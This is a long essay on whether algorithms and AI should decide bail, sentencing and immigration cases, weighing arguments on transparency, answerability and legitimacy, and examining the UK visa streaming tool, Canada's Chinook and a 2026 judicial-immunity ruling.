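Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, think a higher standard for machines is fair in two kinds of case, one of which is malfunction. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, a faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the stabilising software, which pushed the nose down. The plane crashed, and 189 people died. In everyday terms, the software "believed" that the nose was too high, but to prevent another crash, engineers also had to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

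Robodebt, the Australian system that averaged people's yearly income, is a closer example for government decisions. An official could have told someone that she owed money because she had earned too much while claiming benefits. This would have sounded like an ordinary reason, and she could have replied that it was false. Only an explanation of the design would have shown why the system was making the same mistake about so many other people.

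Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes needs this kind of explanation too. If someone with a neurological disorder involuntarily swears at strangers, the disorder explains it better than any wish to insult them. But scientists usually cannot trace a decision through a person's brain, whereas engineers can often inspect a program and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what software does than for what another person decides. They also mention, without developing the point, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy.

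Zerilli and colleagues agree that any decision should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Applying that rule to both judges and software requires more disclosure from software, because disclosure is easier for software. The rule supports making Northpointe publish the weights in COMPAS, but it does not show that a judge should replace a program whose workings nobody can trace. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that a very useful system might justify an exception.

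Their other case is what they call a proper black box, a system whose internal categories match no human concept. A program that recognises dogs may rely on a number calculated from the colours of a few pixels, and nobody can restate that number as a belief about dogs. They argue that such a system cannot give the kind of reasons that Zerilli and colleagues want. A second program can supply an approximate explanation, but nobody can check whether it reflects how the system actually works, so people need a technical account of the system instead.

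This is less of a problem for a risk score based on age and criminal record, because anyone who can run the program can change one of those facts and see how the score changes. A technical account may also be too complex for people to use. HART, a risk tool developed for police in Durham, England, contains nearly 4.5 million decision points spread over hundreds of branching trees. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) concludes that no person could feasibly search them for an explanation. If Günther and Kasirzadeh's demand applied to every such system, authorities could meet it only by testing the system from outside or by choosing a simpler one.

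### Whether reasons bind the person who gives them

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes an assumption behind the double-standard argument, that invented reasons are equally uninformative whoever gives them. He discusses an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then, by sleight of hand, received the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice the swap, and explained why they had chosen that face. When they later chose between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended. Peters concludes that people who give a reason often commit themselves to it, so even an invented reason can guide what they do next.

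A judge who jails a defendant because he has no fixed address will be under some pressure to treat the next homeless defendant the same way. A separate program that explains a risk score has no such influence over the score. It might cite a defendant's age when the score depended on ethnicity, and the mistake would recur until a programmer noticed.

Katz and Zamir found that having to give reasons affected people's decisions much more than language models', which fits this view. But Peters's evidence comes from choices about faces and political opinions, and judges' records suggest that the commitment to stated reasons is often weak. He takes the rarity of accusations of inconsistency as a sign that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. In court, such accusations may be rare only because few people compare one judge's rulings. Immigration judges who were more likely to refuse a claim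 just after granting one could have given a sensible reason each time. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, which seems right, especially where lawyers can hold a judge to her earlier written reasons.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Even if people and machines were equally transparent, their hidden processes might not be equally dangerous. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that AI can be as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it acceptable. Human minds evolved slowly in similar conditions, so their hidden processes are much alike, and people have long experience of them. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. Hill's extreme example is the fear that an AI system might follow its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips,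 which no human decision-maker would choose to do, however opaque their thinking.

He also worries that while people are racist in fairly predictable ways, a program might discover new ways to discriminate and to hide it. A lawyer knows to watch for a judge who distrusts young men, but she might not think to ask whether the order of the parties' arguments decided the case, as it often did for the small language model in Suttle and Lillis's study.

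The gap between Miami's asylum judges shows that Hill overstates how uniform people are. Language models also share several human biases, presumably because they learn from human writing. The Public Safety Assessment uses a published formula, which makes it more consistent than any judge.

Hill says that he would distrust people too if their hidden processes were as varied and as indifferent to human concerns as those of AI may be. He thus judges both people and machines by how stable and safe their hidden processes are. His argument therefore has little force against a simple published score and much more against a language model that its supplier may replace within months.

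### Real judges and ideal ones

In a chapter of *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited by Ryberg and Roberts, Vincent Chiao asks whether judges are more transparent than algorithms. He thinks people should compare sentencing algorithms with what courts do now, not with an ideal that no court has achieved.

Chiao uses bail in Canada as an example. The law requires judges to assess a defendant's risk but does not specify how, so one judge may care most about missed hearings and another about housing and work. A defendant can correct the facts but has little chance of challenging how a judge weighs them. Chiao concludes that traditional ideas of fair procedure do not give defendants a right to challenge the design of a risk tool either. He would leave scrutiny of the design to a specialised regulator. He would choose between judges and an algorithm by comparing their accuracy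 and how much racial disparity each adds to what earlier stages, such as policing, have already produced.

In a reply published in the same collection, *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar agree that a small improvement is worth having. But they argue that nobody can recognise an improvement in sentencing without an ideal to judge it against. They use legitimacy as their ideal, and ask whether judges or machines are better able to make legitimate sentencing decisions.

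Suppose two judges each sentence half of a group of similar burglars, one always giving two years and the other four, and then a program replaces them and gives everyone three. If three years is right, the program has removed an average error of one year. If two years is right, the average error is still one year, and half the burglars now serve a year too long instead of getting the right sentence. Equal treatment may still have value, but how much depends on one's view of what sentencing is for. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine* also asks whether a computer's very consistent sentences are good, principled ones.

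The reply is less persuasive about bail. If a tool reduces missed hearings without jailing more people or treating any group worse, almost everyone can call that an improvement, even if they disagree about the ideal bail system. Chiao's comparison works where people can measure the results and agree on which are better. It is much less useful for deciding what punishment someone deserves or whether a claimant's treatment amounts to persecution.

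The comparison should also account for the possibility that judges will improve. Chiao allows for this when he mentions "reasonably likely versions" of existing institutions. If better training would remove half of the inconsistency between judges, a program has to do better than judges who have had that training.

### One system and many judges

A flawed system repeats its flaw in every case it decides, whereas a harsh judge affects only one caseload. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions also reach widely, such as a supreme court's rulings, which bind a whole country. They would demand more transparency from any decision-maker, human or machine, when the stakes are higher. But on that view, software that decided all of a country's bail cases would have to meet standards closer to a supreme court's than to a single bail judge's. Supreme courts normally decide major cases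 with several judges, after full argument, and publish their reasons and dissents.

Having many judges also helps to catch mistakes. Suppose that each judge wrongly refuses 10% of valid asylum claims and that their mistakes are independent. A panel of three that decides by majority refuses a valid claim only if at least two of them are wrong about it, and the chance of that is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

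Three copies of one program that always gives the same answer to the same case would still wrongly refuse 10%, and running the program again on appeal would correct nothing. Judges' mistakes overlap because they have similar training and read the same news, so a real panel gains less than one whose members make independent mistakes. Disagreement between judges also helps outsiders detect problems. Researchers could see that something was wrong in Miami because some judges granted what others refused. If a single program had refused every Colombian, they would have had no grants to compare with the refusals.

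Uniformity also has an advantage, because a test of one version of a program applies to every case that version decides. Testers can also rerun a case with one fact changed, which, as Volokh noted, they cannot reliably do with a judge. Once testers find a flaw, engineers can try to correct it everywhere at once, and the authority can search its files for the people affected. Zerilli and colleagues point out that prejudice in a person is much harder to remove, although they accept that software can inherit it from records of biased policing.

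Whether a flawed program does more harm than prejudiced judges depends on how quickly someone finds the flaw. Suppose that 100 judges each hear 20 valid claims a month, and that five of them have a prejudice that makes them wrongly refuse one valid claim in 20. Together, the five make five such mistakes a month. A program with the same flaw, deciding all 2,000 valid claims, makes 100 a month. If auditors find the flaw after a month, the program has wrongly refused as many claims as the five judges would in 20 months, and the judges may serve for decades. If nobody finds it for five years, the program wrongly refuses 6,000 claims, compared with 300 for the judges.

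Auditors need access to do this work, and companies and agencies often refuse it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes how they routinely justify deliberate secrecy by citing trade secrets or a fear that people will game the system. Earlier work by the same researchers found that disclosure makes gaming likely only in limited circumstances. For example, a defendant who learns that previous convictions raise his score cannot erase them.

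Even with access, auditors may miss a flaw they did not think to test for, as Hill worries. They can check whether an asylum program treats two nationalities differently, but they cannot count its wrong refusals, because nobody knows the right answers. They also have to repeat the audit for each new version. Being easy to audit counts in a program's favor only if someone audits it. Zerilli and colleagues would require certification and regular independent performance reviews for any system that makes parole decisions, human or not.

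### Which version survives

A program may be unacceptable even if judges are equally opaque, because opacity does more harm when one system decides more cases, makes less familiar mistakes or is closed to inspection. A more modest version of the double-standard argument still holds: people and machines should face the same test, and anyone who wants stricter rules for machines should point to a difference that matters. The fact that nobody can trace how a machine reached its result is not enough by itself, since nobody can fully trace a judge's decision either.

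The same test can also lead to stricter rules for people. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opaque decisions threaten people's autonomy whether a human or a machine makes them. If judges' reasons are often poor, courts could require better ones, or publish each judge's bail and asylum grant rates, instead of lowering the standard for software.

Zerilli and colleagues also make an exception to their argument. If software became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, they think stricter standards for it would probably be justified, since there would be little reason apart from efficiency to use software that was no better than people. Supporters of automation usually base their case on its being much better than people, which is when this exception would apply.

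The modest version still protects some systems from the common complaint that they are opaque. A court that lets judges weigh missed hearings however they like cannot reasonably reject the Public Safety Assessment for opacity, although it might have other grounds, such as inaccuracy or unfairness. But a ministry could not defend using one language model for every asylum refusal by pointing out that officials are opaque too. Officials make different mistakes, and comparing their decisions sometimes reveals some of those mistakes. If one model replaced them all, nobody could count its wrong refusals.

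## Who answers for a decision made by a machine

Suppose a judge jails a man named Daniel before trial because a risk score puts him in the highest category. The score is wrong because a clerk merged his record with that of another man of the same name, who missed five hearings. Daniel spends seven weeks in jail, loses his job and wants someone to answer for it. To answer for it fully, someone must explain the decision, let him challenge it and face consequences if it was wrong. Several people were involved, and each could give him a true answer that doesn't help him much.

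| Who | Their part | What they could tell Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Allowed courts to use risk scores | They approved scores in general and knew nothing about him |
| Court administrators | Bought the tool and chose the threshold | The judge was free to disagree with the score |
| The company | Built the tool | It calculated correctly from the record it received |
| The program | Produced the score | Nothing |
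| The judge | Signed the order | The score looked reliable and she had a few minutes |
| Appeal judges | Reviewed the order | The judge was entitled to rely on the score |

Responsibility is weakest in the middle of this chain. Legislators answer to voters, but only for a law that covers thousands of cases. The company has the most influence over how the score works, but its contract is with the court, and it may keep the weights secret. The program can't be penalized for a mistake. Only the judge and the appeal judges considered Daniel's own case, and the more they relied on the score, the less they can tell him about why he went to jail.

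Courts relied on clerks and police records long before they had software, and a judge working alone could have read the same merged file and made the same mistake. But she would have known that the five missed hearings were her reason, and Daniel's lawyer could have asked her about them.

### Standing behind one ruling

Defenders of automation can reply that people are always responsible in the end, because someone chose to use the system and others chose its data and design. Tasioulas agrees that this responsibility is important but objects that it is a different kind from a judge's. A judge answers to one person for one decision, while designers answer to everyone the system affects, as a group, for choices they made before the cases arose.

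Suppose the designers expected 50 of every 1,000 detentions to be mistaken, and thought this acceptable because judges would have made 80 mistakes. They could defend that choice to Daniel while agreeing that he should never have gone to jail. A judge cannot defend her order that way. She may know that she gets some cases wrong, but by signing it she commits herself to the view that the law requires this man's detention, and she cannot defend the order if she stops believing that.

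In Tasioulas's account, a judge commits herself, by weighing reasons, to following the law, to making her rulings match it, and to a particular ruling as the right one in the case before her. A program cannot ask whether to do any of these things, so it cannot take responsibility for having done them. Better explanations would not remove this objection, because it would apply even to a simple rule-based program whose stated reasons were the real causes of its output.

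Tasioulas thinks people value having an answerable judge even when they lose and think the ruling is badly wrong. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reported that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even if a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. The offenders may also have hoped that a person would be more lenient, so their preference is weak evidence that answerability matters in itself.

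Volokh takes the opposite view, that a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are only means to good decisions. One test of this view is the case of a Virginia judge who lost his post for tossing a coin in a custody dispute. Even if the parents' cases had been perfectly balanced, many people would think he had failed them by not making up his own mind. Volokh could answer that a judge who tosses coins will eventually toss one in a case that isn't balanced. That explains why a court should dismiss him, but not why the parents in the balanced case would feel wronged.

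Tasioulas also values reciprocity, meaning that officials and citizens recognise each other as people who can weigh reasons and act on them. A defendant plans his conduct around the law and argues in court that he kept to it. The judge applies the same law and shows in her reasons that she considered his argument. Tasioulas compares this exchange to a passage in Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Doctors who treat free citizens explain the illness, learn from the patient and get consent before starting treatment. A system trained on old cases resembles the other kind, the slave doctors, who prescribe by trial and error without explaining or listening.

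A defendant who gets four minutes in a crowded bail court may see little of this reciprocity. Tasioulas accepts that it can lose most or all of its value, for instance when rulings regularly depart from the law. He replies that human courts could at least live up to the ideal, so people can reasonably hope that they will. That hope is a good reason to improve bail hearings, but it doesn't give much reason to choose a careless human hearing over a careful automated one.

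### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

In *Justice by Algorithm*, the philosopher Isaac Taylor makes a narrower argument about criminal sentences. He imagines Judge Judy, who weighs everything relevant and chooses each sentence herself, and Judge Joe, who always imposes the sentence recommended by a program called ProTRACTOR. The program is as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence. Few real judges would behave like Joe, but because his sentences are as good as Judy's, the example shows whether anything else is missing when a judge defers to a program.

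Taylor thinks condemnation is missing. He draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who distinguished punishment from mere penalties such as parking fines. Both burden the offender, but punishment also expresses disapproval on behalf of the community. By condemning a crime, the state refuses to go along with it and shows the victim that other people take her rights seriously. The amount of punishment matters too, because it tells the offender, in Robert Nozick's words, "this is how wrong what you did was".

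Many philosophers doubt that the need to condemn offenders could justify imprisoning them, since a public statement would condemn them with less harm. Taylor's argument does not depend on whether they are right. A judge who explains that an offender acted without remorse is already condemning him at the sentencing hearing, and Taylor thinks this condemnation is worth keeping.

Joe's sentences cannot express condemnation because nobody is doing the condemning. If he gives one burglar two years and another four, he has not formed the view that the second burglary was worse. Taylor distinguishes between deserving blame for a decision and being its author. People disagree about whether Joe deserves blame when a generally reliable program recommends an unjust sentence, and Taylor leaves that open, but he claims that the sentences are not Joe's own. If ProTRACTOR, the program Joe uses, had a racial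 bias that nobody could have detected, the biased sentences would not reflect Joe's values. It makes sense to ask Joe why he uses the program, but not why he thought this burglar deserved four years.

To restore condemnation, somebody must control the sentences, and Taylor takes a standard for that control from the debate about autonomous weapons. A commander who can veto a weapon's choice of target has no real control without the time, knowledge and confidence to use the veto. Judges would have meaningful control if they understood a program's recommendation and adopted it because they agreed with it. Taylor doubts that many judges would do this, since programs can be secret or very complex and people tend to trust them too much.

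Taylor accepts that someone other than the judge can condemn a crime. Designers who make a sentencing program punish racist violence more harshly are expressing a view about it. But a private company's opinion of an attack does not show the victim that her community is on her side. Taylor concludes that sentencing needs "meaningful public control", meaning that people entitled to act for the political community must keep moral responsibility for every sentence.

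This would limit how authorities build and buy such programs. When a program learns its rules from data, no programmer chooses them, so officials would need some way to understand its recommendations before they could take responsibility for them. A private firm could do the work, but only under specifications strict enough that its choices were really the public's. A firm that chose the weights itself and kept them secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS, would probably not meet that standard.

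But once Taylor accepts that public designers can do the condemning, it is less clear what Joe's courtroom lacks. The designers judge kinds of burglary and never consider the one in front of Joe, much as legislators do when they set maximum sentences. If that sort of condemnation is enough, a ministry could write ProTRACTOR and Joe could go on following it. If victims and offenders need someone to judge the particular crime, public control of the design cannot replace Judy. Taylor thinks condemning kinds of crime is enough, so his argument is mostly an objection to opaque or privately controlled programs.

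It also gives Daniel nothing to complain about. No court has convicted him, so nobody should be condemning him when deciding on bail.

### Judges who could change places with the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect machines to eventually make fewer errors than people, so they look for a defence of human judgment that does not depend on accuracy. They propose role-reversibility, which holds that in a democracy those who judge should be open to being judged in the same way. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone of fraud today could be a defendant next year, before a jury that might include today's defendant. Jurors can therefore think "there but for the grace of God go I", and their verdict is part of how a community governs itself. A machine does not meet this condition because it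 cannot be a defendant or go to prison.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program could provide mercy, as Volokh argues, if mercy means only leniency in the right cases, but not if it means that someone who could have been in the defendant's position chooses to spare him.

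Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further purposes, and that a system with AI judges might achieve them in other ways. One such purpose might be to stop a privileged group from making rules it will never have to obey. A machine belongs to no such group, and if the people who set its rules were subject to its decisions, they would have a reason not to make the rules too harsh.

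In practice the roles are not very reversible. A professional judge could face a burglary charge, but is much less likely than most defendants to be poor, homeless or without a lawyer. Jurors and defendants could trade places more easily, so the argument is stronger for juries than for judges. However, bail hearings and most sentencing hearings have no jury.

### A judge accused of leaving a ruling to AI

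These arguments would be somewhat weaker if human judges rarely had to answer for their decisions. American judges have absolute immunity from civil lawsuits over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones. In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada applied this immunity to an alleged use of AI.

T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California, was representing himself in a Nevada family case. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Judge Mari Parlade denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a phrase the local rules require. Phillips said his motions did include the phrase, though not in capital letters. He concluded that Parlade must have left the decision to a program and not checked the result. He sued her, arguing that a judge who delegates a whole decision has not performed a judicial act and so has no immunity.

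Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case on August 12, as reported in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026). Courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking whether judges normally do it, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before that judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Navarro wrote that "issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function" and that Phillips had cited no authority showing that Parlade had acted without any jurisdiction. Parlade would therefore be immune even if she had relied entirely on AI.

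Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, points out that no fact in the ruling supports the accusation. Phillips was also a poor litigant to test the question. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge counted at least ten unsuccessful federal lawsuits that Phillips had based on alleged misconduct connected with state courts. Other courts need not follow Navarro, and a stronger case might lead one of them to examine the issue more closely. But Navarro's test depends on the kind of act the judge performed, not on how the judge reached the decision. It would protect Judge Joe as fully as Judge Judy, even though Joe's sentences are not his own in Taylor's sense.

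Volokh, who wrote the Reason article, notes that despite the ruling, a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings against the judge. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied. Yvonne Campos, a San Diego judge, reads this as a warning that judges who sign unchecked AI work can face discipline.

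Judges also have no immunity for acts outside their judicial role. In August 2026 an appeal court let a lawsuit proceed against a Detroit judge who had handcuffed a 15-year-old and put her through a mock trial because she fell asleep on a school visit to his courtroom, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Says Judge Can't Escape Teen Mock Arrest Suit* (2026). Immunity did not block the prosecution of a Wisconsin judge accused of helping a man avoid immigration agents, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules Wisconsin judge cannot claim immunity in immigration obstruction case* (2025).

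A judge who makes a serious mistake will almost never have to pay damages for it, but may have to explain it on appeal and may face discipline. Many American judges can also lose an election. When a program makes the mistake, an appeal court can still reverse the result and the authority can stop using the program, but nobody's career depends on having handled that case carefully.

Officials who deploy a bad system can lose their jobs, as the head of Britain's exams regulator did over the 2020 grading algorithm. But the algorithm disappointed a large share of that year's students at once. An official would be unlikely to lose their job over one man's seven weeks of needless detention.

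The strongest practical argument for using machines is that software can log exactly what information it received, which version ran and what it produced, while nobody can replay a judge's thoughts. A log would have settled whether Parlade used AI, so Phillips would not have had to guess from capital letters. In Daniel's case, it could have revealed the five missed hearings and led to the clerk who merged the files. A good log makes it easier to find out who should answer for a decision, but it doesn't settle who was at fault, and a person still has to answer for it. It also helps only if it exists and someone outside the court can see it.

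### Legitimacy and public acceptance

People might come to accept machine decisions despite these objections. Simmons (2018), in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*, gave 600 people a hypothetical bail hearing in which the judge used a predictive algorithm. He concluded that people are likely to accept such algorithms under certain conditions. He was less hopeful about defendants, who may not see an algorithm as neutral or trustworthy and who get little chance to take part in its decision. Because a judge still made the decision in the hypothetical, the survey is weak evidence of what people would think of a program that decided alone.

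In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu reports a 2026 Northwestern University survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used one daily or weekly. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. In San Diego County, Campos said, only 10% to 12% of 135 judges answered a similar survey, and most were unwilling to discuss their use of AI.

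None of this would show that an authority has the right to use such tools. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish descriptive legitimacy, people's belief that a body is entitled to its power, from normative legitimacy, whether it really is entitled. The two can differ, as with Enron and Volkswagen, which people regarded as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the gap to be especially wide for automated systems because software looks objective, companies often keep it secret, and people stop questioning things they deal with every day. Public opinion still matters, since campaigners can use it to force an authority to change.

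Making accurate decisions does not give anyone the right to make them, because accuracy and fairness concern how someone uses power, not who is entitled to it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who spends impulsively and makes bad investments. You might manage her money much better than she does, but this does not entitle you to take it over.

Consent could sometimes settle who answers for a machine's decision, but a defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Under another theory, from the philosopher John Rawls, the people in power must be able to justify the basic rules with reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept. This works better for basic rights than for detention thresholds, because reasonable people disagree about how many needless detentions to accept for each crime prevented.

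Stone and Mittelstadt have most hope for democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Legislators could regulate risk tools without choosing a program's weights, just as they already license insurance companies and forbid discrimination without setting anyone's premium. No country gives its citizens truly equal influence, but Stone and Mittelstadt think an imperfect democratic process still provides some legitimacy.

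The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI needs no new authorisation, because authorities use it within institutions that already have power over people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that COMPAS gave Northpointe influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state, and that a new holder of power needs its own authorisation. Their reply is convincing for a company that keeps its weights secret, but less so for the Public Safety Assessment, because its rules are public, county officials decide what follows from each score, and the judge can ignore the result.

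A similar problem arises when judges adopt AI tools on their own initiative. Wu reports that courts and judges have often made these choices individually, and that not all use is public. A judge who uses a tool to draw up a timeline is probably within her existing powers. If she lets it settle close cases, the tool's developers gain an influence over people's liberty that no legislature has considered. But authorisation would mainly repair the upper part of the chain. Even if elected representatives had properly approved the tool, Daniel could still find nobody to answer for his seven weeks in jail.

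### People who cannot vote

Some of these arguments are weaker for immigration decisions. A state that refuses someone a visa or asylum normally does not condemn them, and American courts treat deportation as a civil measure rather than a punishment. Taylor's argument therefore gives Nadia, the printer whose asylum claim failed, little reason to object if a program decides her claim. But some immigration decisions do involve blame. An official who finds that a claimant invented an arrest is calling her a liar, and when the State Department revoked students' visas in 2025, it was accusing them of supporting terrorists. People accused in this way could reasonably want the accusation to come from someone who has looked at the evidence and believes it.

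The democratic arguments are weaker too. An official who is a citizen cannot be deported, so she could never be in Nadia's position under that country's law, even if she can imagine having been born in Nadia's town. Nadia also has no vote, and if that makes the state's power over her illegitimate, replacing the program with an official does not solve the problem. Consent might justify some automated visa systems, provided the government explains what it is doing, since a tourist who dislikes automated decisions can go on holiday somewhere else. But Nadia cannot safely go home to avoid the system.

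Tasioulas's argument holds up best. He describes reciprocity at a political level, among members of a community who share its law, and at a cosmopolitan level, among human beings who can all weigh reasons and try to act on them. Nadia is not yet a member of the community, but she can argue that she meets the legal definition of a refugee, and an official can consider her argument and answer it. Her claim to an answerable official doesn't depend on whether she has a vote or whether a refusal condemns her.

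Nadia's lack of a vote may even strengthen that claim. Daniel and his family can campaign against the officials who bought the risk tool, and Lazar's publicity requirement is meant mainly for citizens like them. Nadia's own case may be her only chance to make anyone in the country answer to her.

How much Nadia would lose also depends on what the human process offers. Someone who applies for a visitor visa from abroad may never meet the officer, learn the officer's name or have a right of appeal, so replacing the officer with a program would take away very little answerability. An asylum official, by contrast, interviews the claimant at length, decides whether to believe her and may have to defend the decision before a judge. If a program made that decision, nobody would have to tell Nadia that they had heard her account and did not believe it.

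## How automated steps shape visa, asylum and detention decisions

Immigration authorities that use software usually still have an official sign each decision, and they point to that signature when applicants object. The official may also have to defend the decision before a judge. But software can settle much of a case before anyone signs. It can affect how long an official spends on a file and what the official reads in it. In the United States, software used in detention decisions was reportedly changed so that it could no longer recommend release.

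### Sorting visa applications in Britain

The Home Office handled about 2.9 million applications to enter Britain in 2015/16, most of them from visitors. It had recently begun sorting them with software called the streaming tool, which rated each application green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk. The inputs included the applicant's nationality and records of past visa abuse. The official deciding the application saw the colour. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), an official who wanted to approve a red application had to justify the approval to a more senior officer.

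David Bolt, then the official inspector of Britain's border and immigration system, thought it sensible to sort so many applications. But in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, Bolt (2017) warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". Officials had little time to form their own view. Managers expected 70 to 75 decisions a day on visitor visas, and in November 2016 the Istanbul office averaged 137 per official, or just over three minutes each. Managers also had to check decisions that went against the colour, such as refusing a green application. They did not have to check approved green applications, which made up the majority of all applications, so approving a green application created no extra work.

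Officials in Croydon refused fewer than 4% of green applications in early 2017, but approved nearly half of the red ones. The difference does not prove that the colours influenced officials, because if the tool was good at spotting weak applications, they would have refused more of the red ones even without seeing the colour. The Home Office could have tested this by hiding the colour from officials in a random sample of cases. EIN, a British immigration law website, reported that inspectors were later confident that officials did not refuse red applications automatically. They were less comfortable about the green ones, nearly all of which succeeded.

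The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and anyone with a listed nationality automatically received a red rating. A nationality could be listed because many of its people had been involved in "adverse events", which included overstaying and illegal work but also having a visa refused. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, took the Home Office to court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. British law lets officials examine some nationalities more closely if a minister authorises it, but the claimants argued that the ratings affected the decisions themselves, which the authorisation did not allow.

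The claimants called this a feedback loop, and a hypothetical example shows how it could work. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two countries apply every year, and 100 from each do not qualify. Country A is on the list and country B is not. Officials examine A's applications closely, correctly refusing 90 people and wrongly refusing 60. They look quickly at B's and refuse only 50 people, all correctly. If everyone who gets in without qualifying then breaks the rules, A has 10 rule-breakers and B has 50. Counting both refusals and rule-breakers as adverse events, A has 160 and B has 100. A therefore stays on the list, even though its applicants were no more likely to break the rules and fewer of them did.

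The Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020, before any court had ruled on it. Government lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean the minister accepted the allegations (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). The interim replacement ignored nationality. Staff checked four facts, including whether the applicant had recently travelled to certain countries and whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of their annual income. Applications that met at least three of the four conditions were classed as "non-complex" and went to a junior official, while the rest were classed as "complex" and went to a more senior one.

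In October 2021 the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities for closer examination, and a month later it automated part of the sorting. The current version is called CARS(V), short for Complexity Application Routing Solution (Visits). Neal, Bolt's successor as inspector, examined an earlier version in *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023) and found 41 risk profiles that sent applications straight to the complex queue. None relied on nationality alone, but one combined a nationality with a six-month visit and the place of application. The Home Office justified this profile by pointing out that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. New applicants like the other 94%, who had not claimed asylum, would still go into the slower queue.

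The delay was considerable, as Neal's figures for applications received on 1 November 2022 show:

| Queue | Applications | Decided within 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 92% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 50% |
| Moved from non-complex to complex | 529 | 30% |

Inspectors otherwise thought the new system was an improvement. They judged that it had sorted 96 of 100 sampled applications correctly. In 81 of the 100, they found no sign that the queue had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the official's notes said the queue had been taken into account, but staff said this was standard wording. One Home Office manager defended the new system by comparing it with the old one, under which "red was refuse and green was issue". That description of the old system was close to what the claimants had alleged in 2020.

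The new system could still influence decisions. Junior officials may approve applications but not refuse them, so they must pass any doubtful case to a senior colleague. At the time of the inspection, the cases they passed on did not count towards a daily target of 40 to 50, which gave them a reason to approve. The nationality list still relied partly on how often the Home Office refused people of each nationality for giving false information. Closer checks find more forgeries, so checking a nationality more closely could keep it on the list. The checks do catch real fraud, however, and in Croydon they found 80 to 100 forged documents in one week, notably more than before the new system.

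The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V))* (2023) states that the system uses "basic algorithms" and "is not automated decision making or machine learning". It tells officials to judge each application on its merits, though it also tells them to record the reason for each rating as "outcome of streaming tool". In Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024), a minister likewise said that neither the streaming tool nor its replacement used AI. This may be true, but it does not answer the claimants' objection, because a list of nationalities can sort people unfairly without AI.

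Applicants can learn only part of this. The Home Office removed from the published guidance the characteristics that send an application straight to the complex queue. Neal also found that staff gave credit for travel in the past seven years, although the published policy said five, and that an undisclosed rule treated one age group as non-complex. Officials fear that people would exploit fuller disclosure, and Bolt accepted in a statement published by ICIBI, the inspector's office, that they were right to be wary of "unscrupulous parties". But a visitor who is refused learns only which immigration rules the official thought she failed. She cannot object to a profile if she does not know that it picked out her application. ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers* reported more than 2.75 million visit visa applications in the year to June 2025. Officials refused about a fifth of those they dealt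 with.

### Processing in bulk in Canada

The Canadian immigration department uses software called Chinook to sort and process large numbers of applications. Chinook displays details from many applications in a spreadsheet, so officers don't have to open each file in turn. The department maintains that officers keep final responsibility and that its automated systems mainly sort and process cases, according to *AI and accountability* by Karas (2026), an immigration lawyer who reviewed how the Federal Court has responded.

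In the leading case, *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected to the department's use of Chinook software. The court held that using the software did not by itself make the refusal unfair or unreasonable. It examined whether the decision was lawful and whether a human officer had made it. Later judges have taken the same approach, and applicants who object to automation in general have lost.

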